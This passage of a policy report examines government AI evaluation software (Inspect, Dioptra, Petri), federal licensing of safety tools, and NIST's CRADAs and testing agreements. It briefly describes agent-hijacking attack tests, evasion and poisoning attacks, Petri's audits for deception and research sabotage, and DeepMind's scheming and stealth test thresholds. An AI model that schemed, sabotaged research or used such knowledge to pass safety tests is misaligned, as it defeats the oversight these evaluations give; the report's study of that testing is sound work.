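All these estimates have wide margins of error, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria when METR compared their scores task by task. METR thinks Vivaria's prompts and supporting code helped those two models perform slightly better. The effect was small overall. When METR ran three models on a newer set of tasks, the two programs gave very similar results (for example, 116 and 119 minutes for o3). METR was trying to reproduce its own work, so I would expect larger differences between organisations that hadn't coordinated.

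Companies that want comparable scores need to agree on versions and settings as well as on Inspect. In the security-advice example above, Inspect by default has the model under test grade its own answers. Two companies that kept this setting would be using different graders, so they would need to choose the same one for a fair comparison. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. In the American hijacking tests, the average success rate of attacks on five tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Tests also rely on other people's software, and Arcadia Impact warned that updates to it could change how a test behaved without anyone noticing.

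### Use by developers

The most direct statement from a developer is in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which reports that xAI used Inspect to run CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Grok 4 solved 43% of them without hints. This puts xAI at the second level of adoption, and it may have reached the third, but the evidence is unclear. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a CyBench score of 53% for a newer model but doesn't name the software used.

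xAI gave this later result as its reason for believing that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. If xAI was still using Inspect, a government tool had contributed to a judgement about whether a model was safe to release. Still, the result supported going ahead, so it's hard to tell whether a worse one would have stopped the release.

Anthropic's use is less direct but more regular. In October 2025 it released Petri, in which one AI model tests another in realistic scenarios and a third judges the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic says that Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is the third level of adoption, in which a company builds a tool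 for its own use on top of the government's software. Anthropic doesn't give an example of a Petri result delaying or changing a release.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, the non-profit that Allaire founded and that now develops Inspect with UK AISI. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* says that UK AISI's red team also works on Petri. UK AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. xAI built an internal auditing tool from Petri 2.0, so it may be using some of Inspect's code there too.

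Google DeepMind has contributed tests to Inspect Evals, including 13 of its hacking challenges, which the UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* describes. It also contributed 16 tests of whether models can scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals of their own. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed using these tests to argue that a model is safe if it passes fewer than nine of the 11 situational awareness tests or fewer than four of the five stealth tests. Current models passed three situational awareness tests and two stealth tests.

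A company could use thresholds like these in a release decision. But the presence of DeepMind's tests in the collection shows only that other people can run them in Inspect, not that DeepMind uses Inspect internally.

The evidence is weakest for OpenAI. The Decoder mentions that Petri had a role in a collaboration with OpenAI, but OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly that it uses Inspect. Outsiders can use Inspect to test OpenAI's models and its coding agent, but that does not show whether OpenAI uses Inspect itself. UK AISI named no leading developer in its June 2026 account of Inspect's users, although xAI had already disclosed its use. None of this evidence clearly shows a developer at the fourth level, where it might hold back a model because of a result.

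### Dioptra

NIST's cybersecurity centre built Dioptra to compare attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers swap in different datasets, models, attacks and defences. For example, a researcher could run the same attack on an image classifier with and without a defence to see how much the defence helped.

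Dioptra covers three kinds of attack. Evasion attacks alter the input to cause a mistake, as Lantern's do. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data. In oracle attacks, the attacker tries to work out a model's training data or internal parameters. NIST originally designed the tool for image classifiers, but SC Media reported that users could adapt it to other systems, such as speech recognition.

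A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that Dioptra's open-source development began in 2022 and that it remained in an early "alpha" version until 26 July 2024. Version 1.0.0 added a web interface, user authentication and a record of everything that went into an experiment, so that others could reproduce it. The release helped fulfil President Biden's executive order on AI. Experiments typically needed a lot of computing power, and NIST had officially tested the system on a server with four graphics processors.

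The spokesperson also said that user feedback had helped shape Dioptra. This suggests that some people had tried it, but doesn't show who they were or whether they worked outside government. NIST said only that the tool "could help" developers and users measure the effects of attacks. Neither NIST nor SC Media named a company that used it. Both accounts describe a new release, so they are poor evidence of later use. They support placing Dioptra at the second level at most.

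### Why Inspect has the stronger record

Comparing only Inspect and Dioptra can't establish why Inspect spread further. The tools differ in their timing, the models they suit, the people who built them and the help they got from outsiders, and it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of these. Some of the apparent gap may also come from uneven evidence, because the British government has publicised Inspect heavily, while a company could be using Dioptra without telling anyone.

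Timing alone is a weak explanation. Dioptra was available first, and Inspect had to compete with software that Apollo and METR had already built. But 2024 may have been a good time to ask evaluators to switch, because their own tools were only about a year old and agent tests were becoming more complicated and expensive to maintain.

How well each tool suits language models probably explains more. Someone with an account at a model provider can start using Inspect without hosting a model. Many of Dioptra's experiments need more computing power, and a poisoning experiment requires control over the training data, which customers of commercial language models don't have. But Vivaria was also designed for testing language-model agents, and METR gave it up. Suitability for language models therefore helps explain why these evaluators didn't turn to Dioptra, but not why they preferred Inspect to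 their own tools.

That preference may have had more to do with the developers. UK AISI uses Inspect for many of its own evaluations, so its developers could hear about problems from colleagues who needed them fixed. Art O'Cathain, a software engineer at the institute, said that bug reports and requests from users of Inspect Evals had been very useful in guiding Inspect's development. Apollo's account of quick answers and features added overnight also supports this explanation. NIST collected feedback on Dioptra as well, but there is no comparable account of how quickly it responded or how much its own staff relied on the tool.

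The number of outside contributors is harder to interpret because it could be a result of adoption rather than a cause. Inspect had a little over 50 contributors when Apollo chose it, and more than 240 by June 2026. Apollo planned to contribute improvements because it was becoming a heavy user. Contributors also make the tool better, which attracts more users, so adoption and contributions probably reinforce each other.

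The most revealing comparison may be inside NIST, where staff at the AI testing centre connected AgentDojo to Inspect for their hijacking work. They published it about six months after NIST released Dioptra 1.0.0, and the centre had an obvious institutional reason to use NIST's own tool. But Inspect already supported the testing they needed, which involved a language model that could read messages and use software. They were also working with British red-teamers, so the convenience of sharing a tool may have influenced the choice.

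## Exclusive and non-exclusive licences

Inspect spread as free software partly because the British government kept paying people to improve it. Many laboratory tools have no team paid to do this. A company might finish developing such a tool if it could sell the result, and a licence is the usual way to give it that right.

An exclusive licence makes it less risky for a company to turn a government-developed tool into a product, but it also lets the company decide who can use the tool and what they pay.

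Code written by federal employees has no copyright in the United States, so exclusive software licences are mostly an option for contractor-operated laboratories and universities. The main studies of federal licensing cover patents, so their findings apply only partly to software.

### From disclosure to royalties

If researchers at Oak Ridge invent a new way of searching for attacks on AI models, they have to tell the laboratory's technology transfer office before it can market the invention. Researchers often don't report their inventions. Officials told GAO, for its 2018 study of patent licensing, that some researchers didn't realise their inventions could be patented or were too busy for the paperwork, and that others thought a patent application would take money away from their research.

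The contractor that runs the laboratory then has two months to report the invention to the Energy Department and two years to decide whether to keep ownership. If it keeps ownership, it has another year to apply for a patent. Separately, an owner who waits more than a year after publishing to apply loses the right to an American patent. AI researchers tend to publish quickly, so a laboratory could miss that deadline before anyone asks whether a company might want the invention.

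Patents also cost money to keep. At 2018 rates, a federal agency paid $12,600 in maintenance fees over the life of one patent, the same as a large corporation. NASA lets patents expire if no one licenses them, and lists thousands of the expired ones in a public database for anyone to use.

Finding a licensee is difficult even for the better agencies. NIST officials considered NASA one of the best at promoting its inventions, but NASA officials told GAO that they didn't have several applicants to choose from and would like more. A laboratory with only one interested company can't easily refuse if that company insists on an exclusive licence.

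The two sides then negotiate terms. A typical licence covers:

- Scope. The licence can be fully exclusive, non-exclusive, or exclusive only for one field of use or region. Oak Ridge could give one company the sole right to use its invention for testing medical AI, for example, and license it to anyone for other purposes.
- Payment. The company may owe an up-front fee, minimum annual payments, a royalty on sales, and further payments when it reaches agreed milestones. Contractor-operated laboratories can also take shares in the company.
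- Development. The company promises to bring the invention into use and reports on its progress. A government-operated laboratory must see a plan for this before it grants any licence, but a contractor-operated laboratory need not.
- Government use. The government can use the invention without paying royalties, even if the licence is exclusive.
- Manufacturing. The law generally prefers that companies make the resulting products in the United States.
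- Termination. The laboratory can end the licence if the company doesn't keep its promises. A government-operated laboratory must first give the company 30 days to fix the problem or argue its case.

A government-operated laboratory must also give at least 15 days' public notice of a planned exclusive licence and consider any objections. Developers and independent evaluators could use that time to argue that a safety tool should stay open to everyone. Contractor-operated laboratories such as Oak Ridge don't have this duty, so developers might hear about an exclusive licence only after another company had signed it.

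Outsiders told GAO that federal licensing took anywhere from about three months to more than two years, and that start-ups often need an agreement within three months. GAO's own count was more encouraging, with laboratories signing about 60% of the 132 commercial licences it examined from fiscal 2014 within six months of an application. One NASA laboratory once signed a licence in a week, while officials at a Navy laboratory called anything under six months "highly unusual". GAO's count leaves out companies that gave up waiting, so it probably makes the process look faster than it was.

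A red-teaming tool may be outdated within six months if developers release new models that resist its attacks. NASA offers start-ups a licence with preset terms and no negotiation, and other laboratories could do something similar for safety tools.

Royalties are the most common form of payment, included in 89% of the commercial licences GAO examined and usually set as a percentage of net sales. Up-front fees and minimum payments each appeared in 84%, milestone payments in 24% and shares in 5%. Federal inventors receive the first $2,000 of the income each year before the percentage share described earlier applies. Sharing the income rewards their past work and gives them a reason to keep helping the company, which can matter if they never wrote down much of what they know about a prototype.

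A royalty set as a percentage of sales doesn't suit every AI tool. A developer would probably run red-teaming software on its own models and never sell a copy, so it would owe no royalty. The laboratory would have to charge a flat annual fee or accept earning little from such users.

Laboratories also have trouble checking what happens after a licence is signed. Some people GAO interviewed said licensees sometimes didn't pay unless somebody contacted them. One recalled an agency that had no contact with a licensee for two years.

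### Who will pay to finish the tool?

American officials have disagreed about exclusive licences since the Second World War. In 1945 a federal commission on wartime patents argued that in new fields, "what is available for exploitation by everyone is undertaken by no one." But two years later the Justice Department wanted the government to own almost everything it paid for and to grant exclusive licences only in extraordinary circumstances, so that nobody could charge the public for research it had already funded.

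A made-up example shows why both arguments have some force. Finishing a red-teaming tool costs $3 million, and extra copies cost nothing. Of the ten developers that could use it, four large ones would pay up to $1 million each and six smaller ones up to $300,000 each.

Suppose one company has an exclusive licence and charges everyone the same price. At $1 million it sells to four developers and takes in $4 million. At $300,000 it sells to all ten but takes in only $3 million, which just covers its costs. So it charges $1 million, and six developers don't get the tool.

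If any company can sell the finished tool, competitors copy it and undercut each other until the price is close to zero. The company that paid for the work can't recover its $3 million. Companies expect this, so none of them starts the work. If the government pays the $3 million and gives the tool away, all ten developers can use it.

| Arrangement | Does anyone finish the tool? | Price | Developers reached | Value to those developers, minus the cost of finishing |
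|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence | Yes | $1 million | 4 | $1 million |
| Open competition | No | None | 0 | $0 |
| Government pays | Yes | Free | 10 | $2.8 million |

The calculation changes if the laboratory has already finished the tool, because the $3 million has been spent and exclusivity no longer pays for any extra work. An exclusive seller would still charge $1 million per licence and shut out six developers, who would go without a tool worth a combined $1.8 million to them. The seller's $4 million would only be a transfer from the other four.

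Whether exclusivity helps also depends on the cost of finishing the tool. If it were $800,000, one large developer would gain from finishing the tool for its own use, even if everyone else then got it free. At $5 million, an exclusive seller charging a single price would lose money, although the tool would be worth $5.8 million to the ten developers together. So in this example, exclusivity is only useful if finishing costs between $1 million and $4 million.

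The drawbacks of government payment are that taxpayers have to cover the $3 million and officials have to guess whether developers want the tool. A company risking its own money has a stronger reason to find out first. But the amounts developers would pay don't include most of the benefit to everyone else when a test catches a dangerous model, so a tool could be worth finishing even if it cost more than $5.8 million.

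Some products, such as drugs, are hard for a government laboratory to finish alone. GAO linked 34 approved drugs to 32 licences from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Those licences earned NIH up to $2 billion in royalties from 1991 to early 2020, and three of them brought in more than $100 million each. NIH picked companies that seemed likely to succeed, based on factors such as technical expertise and ability to raise capital.

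Medicine also dominates federal licensing royalties. In GAO's *Federal Licensing Statistics*, which covers six agencies in fiscal 1996 to 1998, the National Institutes of Health received 95.1% of the total. An agency with a promising piece of AI software shouldn't expect similar royalties. A red-teaming program usually needs debugging, documentation and regular updates. This work costs far less than developing a drug, so a developer or a modest grant is more likely to be able to cover it without an exclusive licence.

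### What laboratories have licensed

For its 2018 study, GAO carried out 60 interviews, 38 with agency and laboratory officials and 22 with outsiders such as academics, companies and organisations that help businesses license federal patents. It also examined 222 patent licences that took effect in fiscal 2014 at the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA and the National Institutes of Health.

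Of the 222 licences in the study, 150 allowed a company to sell a product. Of those, 78 were at least partly exclusive and 72 were non-exclusive. The 72 licences that did not allow sales were for research, evaluation or an option to take a fuller licence later, and only 12 of them were exclusive.

The nearly even split suggests that companies will often accept a licence that competitors can also get. It is weak evidence of whether exclusivity helped products reach the market, because GAO recorded the terms at signature and not later sales. Even sales figures might mislead, since laboratories may grant exclusivity mostly for inventions that need a lot of work. The sample also contains little software, with only 15 licences covering patents in computer technology, compared with 49 in biotechnology.

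In *Reinventing public R&D*, Jaffe and Lerner (2001) studied 23 Energy Department laboratories between 1977 and 1997, which let them compare the years before and after the reforms of the 1980s. They counted each laboratory's patents and how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of the patents' importance.

Successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to more than 450 in 1993, while research spending fell in real terms and citations per patent held steady. Universities expanded their licensing work at the same time, going from about 20 technology transfer offices in 1980 to about 200 by 1990, according to *How do university inventions get into practice?* (2002). But as university patents became more common, other inventors cited them less on average.

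Jaffe and Lerner did not test whether exclusive licences worked better than non-exclusive ones. Their yearly counts are still informative:

| Fiscal year | Exclusive licences | Non-exclusive licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0 | 127 |
| 1987 | 14 | 23 |
| 1991 | 29 | 96 |
| 1996 | 82 | 662 |
| 1997 | 68 | 189 |

The reforms made exclusive licences easier to grant, and their number rose. But non-exclusive licences accounted for most of the growth up to 1996, and still outnumbered exclusive ones by more than two to one after the sharp fall in 1997.

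Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California succeeded with many non-exclusive licences. It had to ask the Energy Department for ownership of each patent, which could take a long time, and competitors and members of Congress watched for favouritism. The licensing office responded by advertising its inventions widely and often encouraging companies to accept non-exclusive terms. Its licensing income grew quickly during the 1990s and reached about $2.1 million in fiscal 1997, among the highest of the Energy Department's laboratories. However, Livermore had unusual advantages, including nearby technology companies and investors, and help from the University of California's licensing staff.

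The Idaho laboratory, in a remote part of the state, depended more on start-ups. In 1994 a group led by Lockheed took over its management, giving up several million dollars in fees in return for a share of licensing income. The number of start-ups based on the laboratory's technology rose from none in fiscal 1994 to ten in fiscal 1996.

Researchers who wanted to start a company often needed an exclusive licence to raise money, but the laboratory typically asked for proof of funding before granting one. Some complained that Lockheed had a reason to prefer large corporations, which could pay more up front. By the end of fiscal 1997, Lockheed had received only about $130,000 from its share, a few percent of what it had given up. Licensing income alone may therefore be a weak reason for a laboratory contractor to put much effort into a safety tool.

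Jaffe and Lerner also had a theory about exclusivity, which they could test only indirectly, by looking at changes in contractor. Some Energy Department field staff opposed exclusive licences, and Jaffe and Lerner expected these staff to have less influence over a new contractor. Patents from around the time of a change received roughly one to two more citations each than expected. But the effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between laboratories, and a new contractor could have improved results in other ways.

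Some inventions attract little commercial interest on any terms. Universities and companies turn down ownership of about one in five inventions they make with federal money, most often because they see little commercial potential, according to *Why Universities and Companies Give Up Ownership of Federally Funded Inventions*, a summary of a GAO report from April 2026. A test for a rare but catastrophic capability could easily be one of these inventions, because developers might never pay much for it, however useful it would be to the public.

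### Problems with one owner of a safety test

In the pricing example, the exclusive seller leaves out the six smaller developers. They may need the tool most, since a large developer can afford to build its own tests. Leaving them out also makes results harder to compare, because a regulator or customer would have scores for only four of the ten developers.

Who holds an exclusive licence also matters. If it were an AI developer, competitors would probably hesitate to run that developer's software on their unreleased models, or to tell it which attacks had worked. An independent testing company would be more acceptable to them, but its customers would be the developers whose models it tested, and it might lose business if the test became too hard to pass.

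A company may also take an exclusive licence and do nothing with it. It might lose interest, run out of money or prefer that nobody have the tool. The duty to develop exists partly for this reason. Officials at the National Institutes of Health told GAO that minimum annual royalties also help, because the company loses money every year until it has something to sell. In March 2023 NIST wrote into the federal licensing rules that agencies may use payments to encourage development, which closed one of GAO's 2018 recommendations. These measures do little unless the laboratory checks on the company.

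Large AI developers may not need exclusive licences. People GAO interviewed said that big companies were generally more willing to take non-exclusive licences, while exclusive ones helped to protect start-ups as they developed a technology. A developer that wants to test its own models mainly needs permission to use the tool, and it loses little if others have permission too. The case for exclusivity is stronger if the laboratory wants a start-up to turn a prototype into a product, but start-ups often fail or sell themselves to larger companies.

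### When a licensee changes hands

In 2012 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gave a small American start-up a non-exclusive licence for an improved battery that could store energy for the grid. Five years later the start-up sublicensed some of its rights to a Chinese company. The start-up struggled and used its licence as security for a loan, and its assets were eventually sold to a Dutch company. The laboratory ended the licence in 2022, and the Energy Department then reviewed what had happened.

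That review found that everyone had complied with the manufacturing laws. The laboratory's contractor had asked for more American manufacturing than the law required. But the contractor hadn't kept good track of its licences, and hadn't forbidden the start-up to use this one as security for a loan.

GAO examined the wider problem in 2024, surveying all 17 of the Energy Department's national laboratories and getting responses from 19 universities with department funding. After signing a licence, only three laboratories and one university independently checked who owned the licensee. Standards before signing also varied, with one laboratory looking into any foreign owner with more than 5% of a company and another ignoring foreign owners below 50%.

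GAO also read the standard exclusive licences of 13 laboratories and 13 universities. It checked for clauses that would let the institutions block or respond to risky changes, and judged whether each clause was comprehensive.

| Clause | Laboratories: comprehensive / partial / none | Universities: comprehensive / partial / none |
|---|---|---|
| Change of ownership | 7 / 3 / 3 | 4 / 1 / 8 |
| Transfer of the licence | 6 / 7 / 0 | 4 / 9 / 0 |
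| Sublicences | 5 / 7 / 1 | 1 / 12 / 0 |
| Bankruptcy | 8 / 2 / 3 | 10 / 0 / 3 |
| Use as security for a loan | 3 / 1 / 9 | 4 / 2 / 7 |
| American manufacturing | 6 / 7 / 0 | 1 / 11 / 1 |

The standard licences at nine of the 13 laboratories still had no clause on loans, the gap that had caused trouble with the battery. The signed contracts may have been stricter, although licensees usually ask for looser terms. The scale of the problem is also unclear. About 10% of the laboratories' active licences in fiscal 2022 involved foreign organisations, and in November 2022 no organisation from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, the countries that worried the department most, held an exclusive licence. GAO recommended clearer guidance on ownership checks, and the department agreed.

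For an AI tool, a sale could do more damage and be harder to undo. A laboratory can withdraw permission to use a red-teaming program, but it can't be sure that the buyer has deleted every copy of the code. A sale to another American company could also cause problems. If a leading developer bought the start-up that held an exclusive licence, it would control a test that its competitors relied on. The battery licence was non-exclusive, and the technology still passed to foreign companies. But a non-exclusive licence leaves the laboratory free to supply everyone else.

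These precautions make sense only for code the laboratory wants to control. If anyone abroad can already download a tool, it hardly matters who buys the company that supports it.

Tighter licensing rules can deter companies. In 2021 the Energy Department extended its domestic manufacturing requirement to non-exclusive licences and to products for sale abroad. Under the new policy, an inventor's institution could lose ownership of the invention if a licensee broke the rule. One foreign company with factories in the United States left licensing talks after learning about the terms. Most laboratories and universities told GAO in 2023 that it was too soon to judge how the policy would affect their decisions about patents and ownership. Thirteen of the 19 universities said that some terms, such as "manufactured substantially in the United States", were unclear. That phrase is particularly hard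 to apply to a program written by engineers in several countries.

### Limiting exclusivity

A laboratory can limit an exclusive licence to one field. For instance, a company might get the sole right to sell a red-teaming tool to hospitals if it agreed to adapt the tool to medical software. AI developers could still get the original from the laboratory. Such a licence is most useful when the company's improvements are specific to its field, because the company would have no reason to share general improvements that every user needs, like better documentation.

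General-purpose models also make fields of use hard to separate. The same model might answer a patient's questions in one product and write code in another, so its developer and a hospital could both claim the right to test it.

A division by type of user would work better in the pricing example. The exclusive seller charges $1 million and earns nothing from the six smaller developers, so the laboratory could require the seller to give them the tool free. The seller would still earn $4 million, and all ten developers would have the tool without public money. In practice, the licence would need to define a small developer clearly, perhaps by revenue, to stop large ones from claiming free copies. A real seller would also lose some income from small developers that would have paid full price.

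The licence could protect independent evaluators in the same way. Universities have long tried to reserve some rights when they license inventions. *Intellectual Property Licensing and Transactions* (2022) describes how the Nine Points, a set of principles from 2007, drew attention to these reserved rights and to limits on exclusivity. If a laboratory reserved the right to share a test with non-profits such as METR, they could run it on models from developers that refused to buy it. The government's own right to use the invention could also allow NIST's AI testing centre to run the test, whatever the exclusive seller charged.

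Exclusivity can also end after a fixed time. Suppose the four large developers in the example each pay $250,000 a year instead of $1 million at once. The seller collects $1 million a year and recovers its $3 million after three years, so it might accept an exclusive period slightly longer than that. The six smaller developers would get the tool afterwards.

The National Academies' advice to keep exclusive software licences short makes sense for AI, but three years may still be too long. Attacks that worked on models from three years earlier may not work on the latest ones, so the smaller developers could get a tool that is no longer much use. Large developers might delay buying if they knew the tool would soon be free. The licence would also have to say that the finished version becomes free at the end, or the public might get only the laboratory's original prototype.

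The company could instead give away the code and charge for installation, hosting, training or help with difficult tests. Everyone could then use the same tool, and a bank without AI specialists could pay somebody to run it. But this doesn't solve the problem of who pays to finish the tool. A competitor that hadn't spent the $3 million could sell support for the same free code and charge less.

Paid support is better suited to tools that are already finished, or that somebody else pays to finish. Inspect is roughly in that position, because the British government funds much of the work on the free program. A commercial tracking service can attract customers by connecting to it. If Lantern still needed a lot of work, it would be harder to build a support business around, because the first company to take it on would pay for improvements that all its competitors could use.

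## Joint research and testing agreements

In a joint research project, a company helps a laboratory develop a new tool, whereas a licence covers something the laboratory has already made. Before anyone has spent much money, the company can push for a tool it would use. The usual American contract for this is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

NIST also signs testing agreements, in which a developer lets government staff test a model, often before release, and the staff tell the developer what they found. Officials and companies call both these agreements and CRADAs partnerships. But a CRADA can produce a new tool for both sides to use, while a testing agreement mostly produces findings, and the developer may never see the software used in the tests.

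### How a CRADA works

The laboratory and its partner start by agreeing on a project that interests them both and fits the laboratory's mission. The partner may pay for the laboratory's share of the work. The laboratory can't pay the partner, so a company needs to expect some other benefit to take part.

Before the research starts, the laboratory and the company negotiate who will own any inventions. In a 2002 report on 12 Energy Department laboratories, GAO explained that whichever side makes an invention generally keeps it, and the other gets a licence. A company that wants to own everything can usually do so by paying a laboratory for the whole project, which the department now calls a strategic partnership project. The laboratory gets less from this arrangement, because its scientists don't usually work alongside the company's and it normally has no rights to the results.

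Companies also commonly worry about confidentiality, since anyone can request a federal agency's records. The federal law on CRADAs requires a laboratory to protect trade secrets it gets from its partner. The laboratory can also agree to keep commercially sensitive results of the joint work secret for up to five years. Five years is probably longer than most AI tests stay useful, but test questions about dangerous chemistry could still be sensitive afterwards.

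Approval can be slow. Managers at Los Alamos told GAO that it took about three months, on average, to sign a CRADA once it had funding. In the mid-1990s, four contractor-operated laboratories averaged about seven and a half months for an agreement with a single partner. If a foreign company or government controlled the partner, the laboratory also had to consult the US Trade Representative, which could take up to six months. For larger projects, the Energy Department generally wanted the partner to pay for about 90 days of the laboratory's work in advance, which small businesses found hard.

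Multinationals such as IBM and Procter & Gamble objected to a clause in the department's standard CRADA that required partners either to make the resulting products substantially in the United States or to show some other net benefit to the American economy. Large companies often refused to sign because the clause could restrict their decisions about factories years later. Managers at seven of the 12 laboratories considered the requirement an important barrier.

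### What happened when the funding ended

Money turned out to be a bigger problem than any of these terms. Congress began setting aside funds for partnerships at the Energy Department in fiscal 1991, and began phasing them out in fiscal 1996. GAO's figures show what happened to the number of CRADAs:

| Fiscal year | Money set aside for partnerships | New CRADAs | Active CRADAs |
|---|---|---|---|
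| 1992 | $59 million | 164 | 194 |
| 1995 | $261 million | 424 | 1,088 |
| 1996 | $114 million | 250 | 1,111 |
| 1999 | $59 million | 223 | 841 |
| 2001 | $10 million | 166 | 606 |

The number of new agreements fell in the same year as funding. The number of active agreements took a little longer to fall because many projects were already under way.

Congress had expected research managers to pay for worthwhile CRADAs from their regular budgets. Most were reluctant because a CRADA might help an outside company without helping their own programme meet its goals. Several laboratories told their partners to pay the laboratory's costs as well as their own or lose the project, and Sandia ended 18 CRADAs early in fiscal 2000 for this reason. Oak Ridge, the laboratory that later built Lantern, went from 256 active CRADAs to 79 in one year.

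Uncertain funding also hurt the laboratories' relations with companies. In fiscal 2002 the department's Office of Science could pay for only five of 12 projects it had already approved. Scientists complained to GAO that they would spend a long time convincing a company's managers that a project was worthwhile, and then the funding would disappear. The deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said such experiences create "legends" about how hard the laboratories are to work with.

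The decline was in joint work that cost the government money, and companies were still interested in the laboratories. Between 1992 and 2001, active licences rose from 189 to 1,720, and projects that an outside sponsor paid for in full rose from 350 to 1,527.

GAO got its explanation mostly from laboratory managers, who stood to gain if Congress restored the funds. But the timing supports their explanation, as does the fact that the fall was steepest at laboratories where the special funds had paid for a large share of the partnerships. At the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, CRADAs rose from 14 to 21 over the same period. The laboratory's money came mainly from an Energy Department programme whose mission included working with industry. These numbers don't measure how many companies ended up using what they had helped to develop.

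Like the renewable energy laboratory, the AI testing centre at NIST works with industry as part of its job. But it has only about $10 million a year, so every joint project competes with the centre's own evaluations for staff. A company considering a shared test that would take a year or two has good reason to ask whether the centre can pay for its half until the end.

### DualChem

The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its CRADA with Scale AI in February 2025. Scale is a San Francisco company that mainly sells training data to AI developers. It became the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

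Under the original plan, as Scale AI described it, the company and the institute would develop tests together, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them. A developer of any size could have its model tested once and then choose whether to share the results with government institutes around the world. Until then, the institute's voluntary testing had been with large companies. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive and probably still wouldn't meet demand.

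DualChem, the first benchmark, came out 20 months later, in October 2026. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

Government experts helped decide what the DualChem test should cover and how to categorise its questions (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Chemists, most with advanced degrees, then developed the 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Many safety tests ask for something obviously harmful, but DualChem uses realistic questions about topics such as synthesis and purification, which a student or a poisoner might ask in the same words.

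Scale tested about 30 leading models, which averaged about 50%, and people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. On dual-use tasks, whose results could serve good or bad ends, the people scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a language model's help. Because the assisted score is close to the models' average, the participants may mostly have been passing on the model's answers. A better score on written questions also doesn't prove that someone could carry out the procedure in a laboratory, where a lot can go wrong that a model doesn't observe.

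The results on refusals are probably more useful to a developer. Models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as dual-use. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of risk severity also matched the experts' only weakly. So a developer that trains its model to notice dangerous chemistry can't assume the model will then refuse.

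A good result is harder to define. Most people who ask how to purify a compound have a legitimate reason, and a model that refused all 600 questions would be useless to chemists. Before using the refusal rate as a release criterion, a developer would have to decide which questions its model should answer. DualChem's expert ratings could help with that if the developer were allowed to see them.

### Who gains from DualChem?

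Developers don't get the questions, but Sehwag doesn't explain in the announcement whether NIST or Scale holds them, or whether NIST or anyone else can run DualChem without Scale. If Scale's staff or contractors wrote the questions, Scale probably owns the copyright. The government's advice on scope wouldn't change that, because copyright covers the wording of a question and not the choice of topic.

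A rival evaluator can read the published results and write a similar test, but without the questions it can't check Scale's scoring or offer DualChem to its own customers.

A developer can learn from the published scores for free. To get a score for an unreleased model, it will presumably have to go to Scale, if the 2025 plan still applies. Some developers might not want to, because Scale sells training data to the same companies whose models it tests, and Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after the CRADA was announced. Meta's competitors have an obvious reason to hesitate before showing Scale an unreleased model.

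Scale's biggest gain may be its reputation as the government's partner. In October 2025 it signed a similar agreement with South Korea's AI safety institute, which Scale AI (2025) described as combining its technical expertise with the institute's leadership in research and governance. The market for outside testing is also growing. AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that can say it built a test with NIST has an advantage in competing for that work, even without an exclusive licence.

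On the other hand, Scale did a lot of the work at no charge to the government. Such a small centre would have struggled to recruit the chemists and evaluate 30 models by itself. The government also learned something about models that were already released, whether or not their developers wanted the test. That seems like a reasonable exchange for one benchmark.

The arrangement would look worse if Scale became the only way to get government-backed tests. Fenkell said Scale could "go build this over and over again" in any domain the government cared about. Before agreeing to that, NIST could ask for its own copy of each test and the right to let other evaluators run it. Scale would still have the credit and a head start, but a developer that distrusted Scale could use another evaluator.

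NIST's next CRADA, which CAISI signed in March 2026, was with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software that lets organisations run computations together while keeping each one's data secure. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into evaluating a model when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. If the research succeeds, another evaluator might be able to run a test like DualChem without seeing the questions, and a developer might be able to take it without handing over its model. A partner like OpenMined also raises fewer worries about private advantage, because anyone can use its software.

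### Testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out how two organisations intend to work together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would get access to major new models before and after release to study their capabilities and risks. The institute and its British counterpart planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

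The centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its older agreements, which MeriTalk identifies as those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

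Developers often give the centre versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, so testing only the public version could understate its abilities. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems, which lets the government use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking that a private evaluator wouldn't have. But classified testing limits how much of the test the developer can see, so a company might learn that its model has a dangerous ability without getting the means to measure it again.

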